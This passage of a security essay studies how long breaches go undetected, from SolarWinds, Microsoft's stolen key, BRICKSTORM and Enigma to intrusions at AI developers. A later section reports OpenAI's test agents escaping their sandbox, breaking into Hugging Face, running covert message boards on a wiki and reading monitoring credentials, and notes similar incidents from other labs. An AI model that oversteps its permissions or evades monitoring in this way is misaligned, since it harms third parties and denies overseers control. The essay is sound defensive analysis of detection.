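| SolarWinds, a software company | 2019 | December 2020 | A customer | A route into its customers' networks | Never settled |
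| Microsoft | Unknown, perhaps 2021 | June 2023 | A customer | A signing key, then emails | Never established |
| US federal courts | Unclear | By autumn 2024 | Not public | Sealed records | Stolen logins and an outdated server |
| Bulgarian government | 2021 | June 2026 | A new monitoring system | At least 130 GB of documents | Several routes |

The Yahoo and SolarWinds entries are based on the companies' own disclosures, and the Starwood entry is based on the British data regulator's penalty notice. The Nortel entry comes from Brian Shields, who led the company's internal investigation and later described it to the *Wall Street Journal*. The US courts entry is based on Bleiberg and Tarabay's *Russian hackers lurked in US courts for years, stole sealed files*, which relied on two people familiar with the breach and a report on it that Bloomberg had seen in part.

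Yahoo, SolarWinds and Microsoft all learned of their intrusions from outsiders, and none has publicly established how the intruders first got in. Seven cases are too few to prove that these two facts are connected, but they may well be, because a company whose own monitoring misses an intrusion probably also lacks the records to reconstruct it.

Two of the victims also show the difference between discovering an intrusion late and failing to act on it. Nortel discovered its intruders in 2004 but did little beyond changing the stolen passwords, and the intruders apparently kept their access until 2009, the year the company went bankrupt. Yahoo discovered one intrusion late and failed to act on another. It didn't know about the 2013 theft until law enforcement gave it the stolen data. But its security staff knew in late 2014 that state-backed hackers had got into users' accounts, and an inquiry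 by the company's directors later found that managers had failed to follow up. Of these three intrusions, only the 2013 theft helps show whether a company can still learn from an intrusion it didn't know about at the time.

### BRICKSTORM and the missing first months

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a network, and it went unnoticed for 393 days on average. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, mostly at law firms, technology companies and outsourcing firms. They suspect that hackers linked to China were responsible.

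The intruders installed the backdoor on appliances such as firewalls and the servers that manage a company's virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). These devices can't run the security software that companies install on laptops and ordinary servers, and many companies don't have a complete list of them. Kutscher adds that the devices have little storage of their own, so investigators often find few traces on them.

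The intruders captured administrators' passwords from an appliance and logged in as them. In at least two cases they then cloned important servers, such as the one that holds the company's password records. They never switched the clones on, so the clones' security software never ran. They could open a clone's disk like any other file, take the passwords and delete the clone. In one log published by Yoder and colleagues, the whole operation took 28 minutes. The intruders could also use real passwords to log in to a company's internal code store and download its contents, much as an engineer would.

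Investigators often couldn't establish how the intruders had first got in, because the logs from that time had expired. A victim that keeps logs for the standard 90 days has no record of more than three-quarters of a 393-day intrusion. The intruders also ran scripts to hide how they had entered, so keeping logs for longer would not have helped every victim. In at least one case, investigators found that the intruders had used a zero-day attack.

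Keeping logs for longer would probably have helped many victims. Suppose that such intrusions last 393 days on average and that the victim is equally likely to discover an ongoing intrusion on any given day. With 90 days of logs, the victim could trace about 20% of intrusions back to the first access. That share rises to about 60% with a year of logs and about 84% with two years.

Some evidence lasted longer than the logs. In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM before anyone looked for it, but investigators found it in old backups. Windows servers also keep a record of who connected to them, which often goes back much further than their ordinary logs. Both kinds of evidence can exist even if no one planned to use them to investigate a break-in. An AI developer that wants to be able to investigate old thefts might therefore start by checking what it already keeps for other reasons.

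Discovery did not always end the intrusion. At one company, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months later. They were evidently watching the investigators. A company that tested its repairs for only a few weeks would have found nothing and declared itself safe too early.

The victims could still learn that nobody was monitoring their appliances, which passwords to replace and what the intruders were looking for. Other companies could learn less than usual from these victims. Yoder and colleagues found no case in which the intruders used the same malware file or control address against two victims, so a list of addresses from one company would not help the next. They recommend searching for behaviour instead, such as an appliance logging in to a desktop computer, and released a scanner for the backdoor.

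### The Microsoft key that nobody could trace

In 2023 intruders read the email of senior American officials using a signing key they had copied from Microsoft. Copying a key, like copying model weights, leaves the original working. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that the US government had set up to study major incidents.

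When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, the login system issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with a copy of the key can make a valid pass for any user without knowing a password. The intruders, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China, had a key from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but hadn't. The company replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped entirely after the work caused a major outage, and it had no alarm to alert staff to keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes as well.

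Microsoft did not notice the intrusion. The US State Department's security staff saw odd access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, called Big Yellow Taxi. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. The rule relied on a log of which programs open which mailboxes. That log was available only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

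Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into the State Department's devices. On 26 June it discovered that the tokens they were using had not come from its login system. By then the intruders had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They had reached the accounts of 22 organizations and 503 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

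Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, which was that the group had taken a crash dump containing the key during an earlier intrusion. A crash dump is a copy of a computer's memory saved when the computer fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November, but other companies were left to learn from the published explanation until 12 March 2024, when Microsoft corrected it after repeated questions from the Board.

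The same group had earlier been inside Microsoft's corporate network, between April and August 2021. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought that company in 2020 and gave the engineer access to its own network. If the group copied the key during the 2021 intrusion, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two. It considers a connection likely because it knows of no other intrusion by the group. That is a weak reason to rule out other intrusions, since Microsoft may not have discovered them all. The Board also noted that the group may have taken other keys and sensitive data, and nobody has determined whether it did.

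Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had been stolen, including an insider who took it when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would notice if it did. The second and third tasks do not depend on the first, so a victim that never learns which route the thief used can still close all 46, though this takes much more work than closing one. It may even end up safer than a victim that knows the route and closes only that one.

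The theft was discovered only because the thieves used the key on Microsoft's systems, where a customer was keeping logs. If they had not used it, Microsoft would probably still not know about the theft. Someone who steals model weights can use them without going back to the developer's systems.

### Enigma and the inquiries that found it safe

An organization can have strong evidence that somebody is reading its secrets, investigate willingly and still reach the wrong conclusion, as the German armed forces did in the Second World War. They enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a typewriter-like machine that scrambled each letter through turning rotors and a board of cables. The operator set both according to a daily key.

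Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a history that the US National Security Agency kept secret until 2007, describes a series of German inquiries. In late 1939, after Germany conquered Poland, German cryptanalysts obtained proof that the Poles had been reading Enigma messages for several years before the war. The proof included Polish copies of decrypted German messages.

The Germans responded by studying the machine again and found a real weakness. At the start of each message, the operator sent that message's setting twice in enciphered form, and the repetition could sometimes reveal the key. In 1940 they changed this procedure and increased the number of cables from six to ten. They doubted that the Poles had exploited the weakness, because that would have required either a special machine or a very long operation with punched cards. They had corrected it anyway, so they concluded that Enigma was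 safe.

The new procedure defeated the Polish technique, but the British were already developing another that did not depend on the repeated setting. It relied on guessing a phrase that the message probably contained, such as the heading of a weather report. A correct repair based on an old intrusion can therefore come after the attacker has found another way in.

*How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (Ratcliff, 2003) attributes the Germans' mistaken confidence in Enigma to statistics and a neglect of how cipher machines work in practice. Operators chose three rotors from five and put them in order, which allowed 60 arrangements. The three rotors had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, and there were about 150 trillion ways to connect ten cables. Multiplied together, these give about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. Trying them all at a million per second would take about five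 million years.

With a guessed phrase, the British could test each of the 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 rotor settings separately. A wrong setting usually led to a contradiction, such as a cable that had to connect the same letter to two different partners, so their machines could reject it without trying the 150 trillion cable arrangements. The machines could test all the rotor settings in hours.

The Germans received further warnings in August 1943. Their military intelligence service reported that, according to an agent in the US Navy Department, the Allies were reading orders to German submarines. The German navy also noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every rendezvous of its submarines over several days that month. It left unresolved whether the Allies were reading its messages and preferred to blame radar and treason.

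Two captured Polish officers told their interrogators in 1943 or 1944 that Poland had read Enigma messages before the war. Both had been too senior to know the method. They remembered that a German change had suddenly stopped the Poles from reading them, but not when it happened. The Germans had made several changes and could not tell which one the officers meant. They concluded that the problem was an old one and did not pursue it.

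Secrecy within the German forces made detection harder. The navy apparently never heard about the decrypted messages found in Poland, and the armed forces high command never heard about the agent in Washington. Meyer attributes the high command's ignorance to an order from Hitler limiting who could know what. An investigator who knew of both would have had evidence that the Allies had read Enigma before the war and were reading it again.

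From 1943 the Germans behaved as though someone was reading Enigma, but they thought traitors were handing over the keys or the enemy was capturing them. They investigated people who had access to the keys, spread their messages over many more keys, and ordered some units to keep secret information off Enigma. Meyer believes these measures made the codebreakers' work much harder, although the diagnosis was wrong. But the Germans also sent their most sensitive messages by a cipher teleprinter that they considered completely secure, and the Allies were reading those messages too.

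In 1944 the German navy finally asked a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the security of its Enigma machine. Within a few months he showed that a codebreaker who knew 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but too late to make a difference. The evidence he needed was in the machine itself, so the navy could have found the weakness earlier by asking someone to try to break the cipher, even without catching a codebreaker.

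British and American forces had clearer evidence than the Germans did that some of their messages were being read. In 1942 the British captured a German radio intelligence company in North Africa, and the British army then changed all its ciphers. When the Americans discovered that Rommel was benefiting from messages their military attaché in Cairo sent to Washington, they gave him a cipher machine. Meyer concludes that organizations generally adopt a completely new cipher only after a shock. The Germans had heard from prisoners and spies that somebody could read Enigma, but had not been shown how it was done.

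Meyer also questions the belief that a spy loses his access as soon as his victim learns of it. The Germans had learned of the Polish success in 1939, but the Allies kept reading Enigma until the end of the war.

### What is lost while nobody looks

Logs are usually the first evidence to disappear. Microsoft gave 15 May 2023 as the start of the email intrusion, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft had relied on logs that it kept for only 30 days. That date is 32 days before the State Department called Microsoft, so it may be when the surviving logs began rather than when the intrusion did. However, the group set up its first known server for the operation only days before 15 May, which suggests that the date could be about right.

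After Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was a victim, the department obtained the more detailed logging, but this recorded only activity from then on. Some logs of earlier activity had never existed, so the department depended on the partial logs Microsoft could share. Microsoft's initial reports dated the access to 21 June, but later logs showed access as early as 6 June. Improving record-keeping after a late discovery can help an organization investigate future intrusions, but it can't recover records that were never made.

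People also forget or leave. The Germans lost their best clue because the Polish officers were unsure of one date after only a few years. In the Bulgarian case, several ministers and governments left office during the five years of the intrusion. An engineer who could have said at once that no colleague would copy files at three in the morning may have left by the time somebody asks.

Delay can also make a lesson obsolete. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016, discovered the intrusion in September 2018 and shut down Starwood's reservation system at the end of that year, so anything it learned about that system's weaknesses was useful for about three months. The more lasting lesson was to search an acquired company's network thoroughly before connecting to it. Microsoft could have learned the same lesson from the engineer at Affirmed Networks.

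AI developers replace their equipment and software quickly, so a developer that discovers a three-year-old theft may find that the system the thief used no longer exists. The replacement may have closed the thief's route by accident, but the same weakness, such as a habit of leaving old accounts open, may equally have persisted, and nobody could prove this without the old system.

### What a victim can still use

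A victim that discovers an intrusion years later still learns that someone wanted its data and was able to get it. That alone may justify searches that managers would otherwise have considered a waste of money. In the Microsoft case, discovery also gave the company a new way to detect the intruders. Once Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key, no legitimate system was using it, so any attempt to use it had to come from the intruders. Microsoft used those attempts to work out which accounts they had targeted.

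Outsiders may have evidence that the victim lacks. On 21 June 2023 the US government obtained a copy of the disk from a server the intruders had rented, and the State Department later used the copy to identify another compromised account. This was possible because the operation was recent. After several years the intruders would probably have stopped renting the server, and the hosting company would have reused the disk.

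Microsoft is also the best example of a victim that discovered an intrusion late and then changed substantially. Within weeks of disclosing the intrusion, it promised to give customers without the premium licence access to detailed logs of who opens their email. In November 2023 it launched a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In September 2024 it reported that it now stored the signing keys for consumer and business accounts in hardware modules and replaced the keys automatically. It also reported that it would keep its login systems' security logs for two years and that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme.

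Some of these reforms closely match the known faults. Automatic replacement would have retired the 2016 key on time, and the customer logs would have given the other victims a chance to notice what the State Department noticed. Microsoft could make both changes without knowing how the thieves had obtained the key. The figures are the company's own, but Joyce (2024), a Board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to remove outdated technology and strengthen its basic security.

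It is hard to judge how much of the reforms was due to the discovery itself. The Board concluded that Microsoft had given security too low a priority, so before 2023 the company was partly unwilling to improve it, as well as uninformed. Microsoft also faced angry customers in the US government and a public inquiry. The reforms did not make it secure at once. In January 2024 it disclosed that hackers working for another state had got into corporate email accounts, source code and internal systems.

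The SolarWinds intrusion led to more visible changes at the company's customers than at the company itself. The intruders had used its software to enter at least nine federal agencies, and in 2021 the White House told agencies to keep most logs for 30 months, with the first 12 months quickly searchable. Under the same assumptions as before, 30 months of logs would cover about 90% of intrusions with durations like those of the BRICKSTORM intrusions. The need to keep logs longer follows from the late discovery, whether or not anyone finds out how the intruders got into SolarWinds.

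The US courts are a less encouraging example. Bleiberg and Tarabay report that the courts also discovered a breach in 2020, which the government linked to SolarWinds, and spent years analysing their weaknesses and planning repairs. Hackers still had access to sealed records for several years, partly through an outdated server. Nobody has said publicly whether the two breaches are related. If the second began before 2020, the first investigation missed it; otherwise, the repairs came too late or did not cover that server. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg that Congress does not give the courts enough money to protect their data.

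### A reform that came before the discovery

In Bulgaria, an improvement in security led to the discovery. According to Realtid's *Hackare satt i EU-lands regering i fem år*, the government began introducing a national monitoring system in November 2025, a two-year project that costs about 83 million euros. Velizar Varbanov, the national cybersecurity coordinator, said in Fakti's *Expert* that the first alert came on 23 June 2026, when an employee seemed to be working outside office hours while he was not at his workplace. Reuters' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* dates the detection to August, when the government made it public.

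Investigators found several hundred infected devices and malicious files dating from 2021. The intruders, who probably belonged to several groups, had used deceptive emails, software flaws and stolen accounts. Ivan Vasilev, the minister in charge, explained in BNT's *Minister of Innovation* that nobody had noticed for five years because the existing security measures did not work together as one system. The investigators could identify this systemic cause, the kind Nelson and colleagues ask for, without tracing every route the intruders had used.

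The government is now extending the monitoring to 28 municipalities and to regional administrations, tightening control over administrators' accounts and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also asked prosecutors to examine what officials did and failed to do during the five years. Most of these reforms are still under way, so they show willingness to improve more than they show better security. The plan includes 90 days of closer monitoring, but a backdoor set to wait for several months, like the one in the BRICKSTORM investigation, might outlast it.

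Vasilev assured the public there was no sign that the intruders had obtained citizens' personal data. Sega's *Пет години кибершпиони са имали пълен достъп до държавните институции* objects that he never made clear how officials knew this, or whether the documents contained personal data about employees and others. After five years, officials may have found no sign only because the evidence had disappeared.

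The intruders took at least 130 gigabytes over five years. That minimum averages about 71 megabytes a day, less than many office workers send in email attachments. At that rate, copying a two-terabyte AI model would take about 77 years. Someone stealing model weights would have to copy data much faster, so he probably couldn't do it unnoticed for five years. But he would also need far less time inside, and a monitoring system installed after he left might find nothing.

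### The cases missing from the list

Like the dwell-time figures, the table covers only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. It shows that thefts are sometimes discovered years later and that victims can still learn from them, but it does not show that most thefts are discovered.

These cases give some reason to suspect that there are others. According to Realtid, the Bulgarian ministry thinks the intrusion would probably never have come to light without the new system, and other governments may be running networks as poorly connected as Bulgaria's were. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* describes dozens of then known victims and attacks going back at least three years, all of which had come to light within four months. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports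 that Google expects organizations may keep finding traces for at least two more years. Google can make this forecast because investigators know what to look for, so nobody can make a similar one for a backdoor that no investigator has seen.

The list is also biased towards victims that reformed. Outsiders mostly hear about a late discovery when a regulator, court, journalist or public inquiry gets involved, and these also press the victim to improve. A company that discovers an old theft, tells nobody and changes nothing will not appear on the list. Microsoft's reforms therefore show what is possible under heavy public pressure, but a typical victim may do much less.

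In the case of Enigma, historians can compare what the codebreakers achieved with what their victims knew. The Germans had suspicions during the war, but Meyer reports that their senior cryptographers still considered the machine unbreakable afterwards. The wider public learned that Enigma had been broken only in the 1970s, when Britain allowed a former intelligence officer to publish his memoirs. By then the West German Foreign Office had long since adopted a much more secure machine.

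## How soon AI developers have noticed their own breaches

AI developers might notice breaches sooner than Nortel or the Bulgarian government did, because they know that spies want their work and they can use their own models to read the logs. The record is short, but six incidents that came to light between 2023 and late 2026 give a first idea of how quickly they notice.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Who noticed first | What is known about weights |
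|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Google engineer copies trade secrets | May 2022 | December 2023 | Google's staff | The stolen secrets concerned chips and software |
| An outsider reads OpenAI's internal messages | By April 2023 | By April 2023 | Not public | OpenAI says he reached only company-wide Slack channels |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI locked down the weights of the main model involved |
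| Hacktron, a security firm, enters OpenAI's systems | July 2026 | When Hacktron reported it | Hacktron | OpenAI says the code repository holds none |
| Someone hides a recorder at OpenAI | About 28 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | OpenAI's security staff | OpenAI has "no indications" that the accused took any |
| Cathedral, a security firm, enters Anthropic's systems | By early October 2026 | Partly before Cathedral reported it | Anthropic's monitoring, by its own account | Anthropic says nobody reached them |

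### Two insiders

The longest known delay was at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded confidential files to his personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement of the first charges. According to the indictment, Google's staff noticed another upload in early December 2023. On 29 December they learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. They then searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads, 587 days after the first one.

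Google was already collecting that history. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that the company logged its employees' file transfers and ran software to stop confidential data from leaving, which Ding allegedly got around. Google's records also went back far enough to show the earlier uploads, the last of which was 241 days old on 29 December. A company with 90 days of logs would have found only what he did that autumn and winter.

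Establishing the extent of the theft took time, even with good records and a suspect. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in March 2024 and more than 1,000 in February 2025, when the US Department of Justice announced new charges in *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the trade-secret convictions stand.

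The stolen secrets described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The evidence at trial covered more than two thousand pages. Even with diagrams, that many pages would probably fit in a few hundred megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is thousands of times larger. Google's failure to notice someone taking the documents therefore doesn't show that it would fail to notice someone copying its model weights.

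OpenAI found a hidden recorder about two days after it was planted. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates this to about 28 September 2026. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that OpenAI staff found the device during a security sweep on 30 September.

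Alfozan has been charged with illegally intercepting conversations or trying to, but he has not been convicted. His lawyer denies the suggestions of foreign involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). According to Mint's article, the lawyer also said that prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

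A routine sweep can find a device that triggers no alarm, but how soon it does so depends on how often staff look. For example, if OpenAI's staff swept a room once a week, they would have a 29% chance of finding a recorder left there for two days.

OpenAI found the device but could not tell what it had lost, because the recorder's contents were encrypted and staff could not read them. The room had no security camera when somebody installed the device, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September.

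He also allegedly used an AI tool for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. A search like that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work through monitoring.

### Intruders who reported themselves

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into the company's main code repository. They began work on 23 July, according to Trent (2026) in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. They had access by 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, and reported it themselves through the company's bug bounty programme. OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of the report and paid the researchers $6,500.

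OpenAI therefore acted quickly once it knew about the intrusion. The case doesn't show how long OpenAI would have taken to notice the researchers without their help, because they didn't stay. According to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), they proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. Like ransomware gangs, researchers who want a reward have to reveal themselves to be paid, so their intrusions also make discovery look quicker than it would be with a spy.

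Cathedral broke into Anthropic in much the same way. Its staff tried for a few days and failed. Its AI agents then got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Cathedral reported this to Anthropic in early October, and the *Washington Post* made it public on 26 October.

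Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off Cathedral's access the same day. If so, this is the only outside intrusion in the table that a developer's own monitoring is known to have noticed first. But the agents had already reached the transcripts by then, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) comments that detecting an intruder is not the same as stopping him.

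Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the reward programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Anthropic could hardly know this unless its records contained more than Cathedral had reported, which suggests that the logs were fairly good. Cathedral answers that it kept its access to a minimum. Each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells security services and gains from an alarming report, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

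In the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, an outsider got into the company's internal messages. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, reports that OpenAI told its employees in April 2023, but neither Morris nor The Indian Express gives the date of the first access, so the dwell time is unknown. The Indian Express says that the intruder took details about GPT-4, while OpenAI says that he reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both accounts may be true if employees discussed GPT-4 in those channels.

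The public learned of this intrusion from the *New York Times* in July 2024, fifteen months after the employees did. OpenAI had not told the FBI or other law enforcement. The hacker was apparently not working for a foreign government, but that is hard to confirm without an investigation.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

Developers have also been slow to notice what their own AI agents were doing. On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began breaking into Hugging Face, and they continued until 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

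On 19 July, an alert about other activity on OpenAI's systems led its staff to investigate. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. OpenAI thus linked the agents to the attack nine days after the attack began, using its own alert and Hugging Face's findings.

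OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. Staff took the software offline, closed the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day by a different route.

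OpenAI took 55 days from 26 May to understand what its agents were doing, although its staff had noticed something three times. Of the steps that Nelson and colleagues recommend, OpenAI failed mainly at those after the first. It did not establish the full extent of the activity in early July, so its repair was incomplete. The managers responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the message board was.

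The decision on 27 June also shows how an innocent explanation can mislead. Staff who test models for hacking ability expect to see activity that looks like hacking. If a thief's activity resembled such a test, they might assume it was part of the test.

Another group of OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. The activity later stopped abruptly after people or organizations connected to OpenAI visited the site, and independent researchers inferred that the company had found out. OpenAI confirmed the activity only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had learned of it.

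Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's 30 July disclosure concerned tests going back to April, so more than three months may have passed before it discovered the earliest breach. An incident in June at Australia's Medicare portal became known only in August.

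All of this is indirect evidence about the theft of weights. In one way, an agent should be easier to notice than a spy, because it runs on the developer's own computers, often writes down its reasoning, and works alongside many copies whose activity is conspicuous. If a developer takes weeks to understand what its own agents are doing, it may well take longer to notice a careful spy.

A transfer of weights should be easier to notice in another way, because of its size. The agents took one private file of 731 megabytes, about 1/2,700 the size of a two-terabyte model, so an alarm for very large transfers would not have gone off. The agents were also working in a research environment. A developer may more closely monitor the storage that holds its weights, which these incidents did not test.

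### What "no indication" can mean

After each of these intrusions, people asked whether anyone had taken a model. Developers' answers have varied, and how strong each one is depends on its wording.

After Hacktron's intrusion, OpenAI said that its main code repository does not contain model weights. That statement doesn't depend on what the intruders did there, and it leaves open whether someone could have reached another system from the repository. The Hacktron researchers chose not to find out.

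Anthropic made a different claim about Cathedral, that nobody reached the weights. To know this, the company needs either a record of who accessed the storage holding the weights or good reason to think the compromised systems were not connected to it.

OpenAI was more cautious after it discovered the recorder, saying "we have no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights". The statement concerns one employee, and "inappropriately" leaves open whether he had accessed any weights with permission. It also covers only what OpenAI knew at the time, which was reasonable because the FBI was still investigating.

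In April 2026, a small group began using Mythos, an Anthropic model restricted to selected organizations, without permission. The group gained access through a contractor on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group asked only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice.

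Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of a breach on its own systems. That may well be true, but the group had got in through a contractor. Its members could use the model but did not have its weights, so this was not the kind of theft that concerns the pessimist. Still, the case shows that a developer can truthfully report finding no breach of its own network while unauthorized people are using its most restricted model.

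A statement that there is no indication of theft is only as reliable as the search behind it. If there is a 10% chance that an intruder copied the weights, and a search of complete records would reveal the copying 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 1.1%.

Now suppose he was inside for 393 days, like the average BRICKSTORM intruder, and the records cover only the last 90. If he was equally likely to do the copying on any day, a check that finds nothing lowers the chance of a theft only to 8.1%. If nobody checks, it stays at 10%. In all three cases the company could truthfully say it had no indication of a theft.

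In the recorder case, Alfozan had joined OpenAI in July 2025, about fifteen months before his arrest, so a check of the standard 90 days of logs would cover about a fifth of his employment. OpenAI may have kept its logs for much longer and checked all of them, but it did not say in its statement how far back its staff looked.

Logs can also be incomplete or unreliable. They may show that an account opened a file but not whether the user copied it. An employee who works with the weights every day leaves much the same record whether he is doing his job or stealing them. An intruder may also interfere with the monitoring. During the July incidents, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The agents didn't necessarily alter any records, but a thief with the same credentials might try to.

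A more informative statement would describe the search. For example, a developer could say that it has a record of all 212 times someone opened the storage holding its weights since January 2025, and that its staff matched each one to an approved request. It could add that it keeps the records on a separate system the intruder never entered, and that an outside firm repeated the check. If some of this would help attackers, the developer could give the details to an auditor and publish only the auditor's conclusion.

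No developer has confirmed a theft of weights in any of these incidents. On 26 October 2026 Infobae counted three intrusions in three months (Hacktron's, Cathedral's and the hidden recorder) and noted that none had reached a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, and none seems to have been publicly confirmed since, at least until late October 2026.

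That record may lag well behind events. Google took about nineteen months to discover Ding's first uploads, and the public waited fifteen months to hear of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. A theft of weights that began in February 2024 and was subject to both delays would not become public until December 2026.

### What the developers changed

The developers made changes after the incidents they knew about. In its technical report, OpenAI said it was restricting outbound connections from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. The report also lists tools that monitor the approved connections for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes of data. A volume alarm is well suited to catching a thief who copies weights, though unlike an egress limit, it doesn't slow a large transfer.

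OpenAI is also adding decoys that no legitimate user should touch and automated checks that its alarms work. It had already removed the software that the agents used to escape from its research environment. Such barriers also obstruct human thieves, so a developer can improve its defences against theft by learning from a different kind of incident.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of what models write while they reason. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a weaker test than detecting a new attack, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like. The monitoring also wouldn't help against a thief who works by hand, since there would be no model reasoning to read.

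In August Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of OpenAI's internal security initiative, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one of The Indian Express's sources. OpenAI says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people told Reuters that it had not done so before.

Employees had been warning OpenAI's managers since before late 2022. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with the company's leaders and board, and that some came away thinking managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo in 2023 about the danger of Chinese spying and shared it with board members after the intrusion that year. OpenAI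 dismissed him in 2024 and said the memo was not the reason.

If these accounts are right, OpenAI was uninformed and also partly unwilling to improve its security. It also knew about the 2023 intrusion, yet employees kept complaining about its controls. The July 2026 incident was different because it was public, and it led to questions from members of Congress and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. A scandal may therefore change a company more than private knowledge of a breach does. Bana and colleagues similarly found that publicity pushed firms towards hiring security staff.

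OpenAI disputes the criticism. Its spokeswoman Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is among the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions show that its security programme is working. OpenAI added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced plans for another "internal security sprint".

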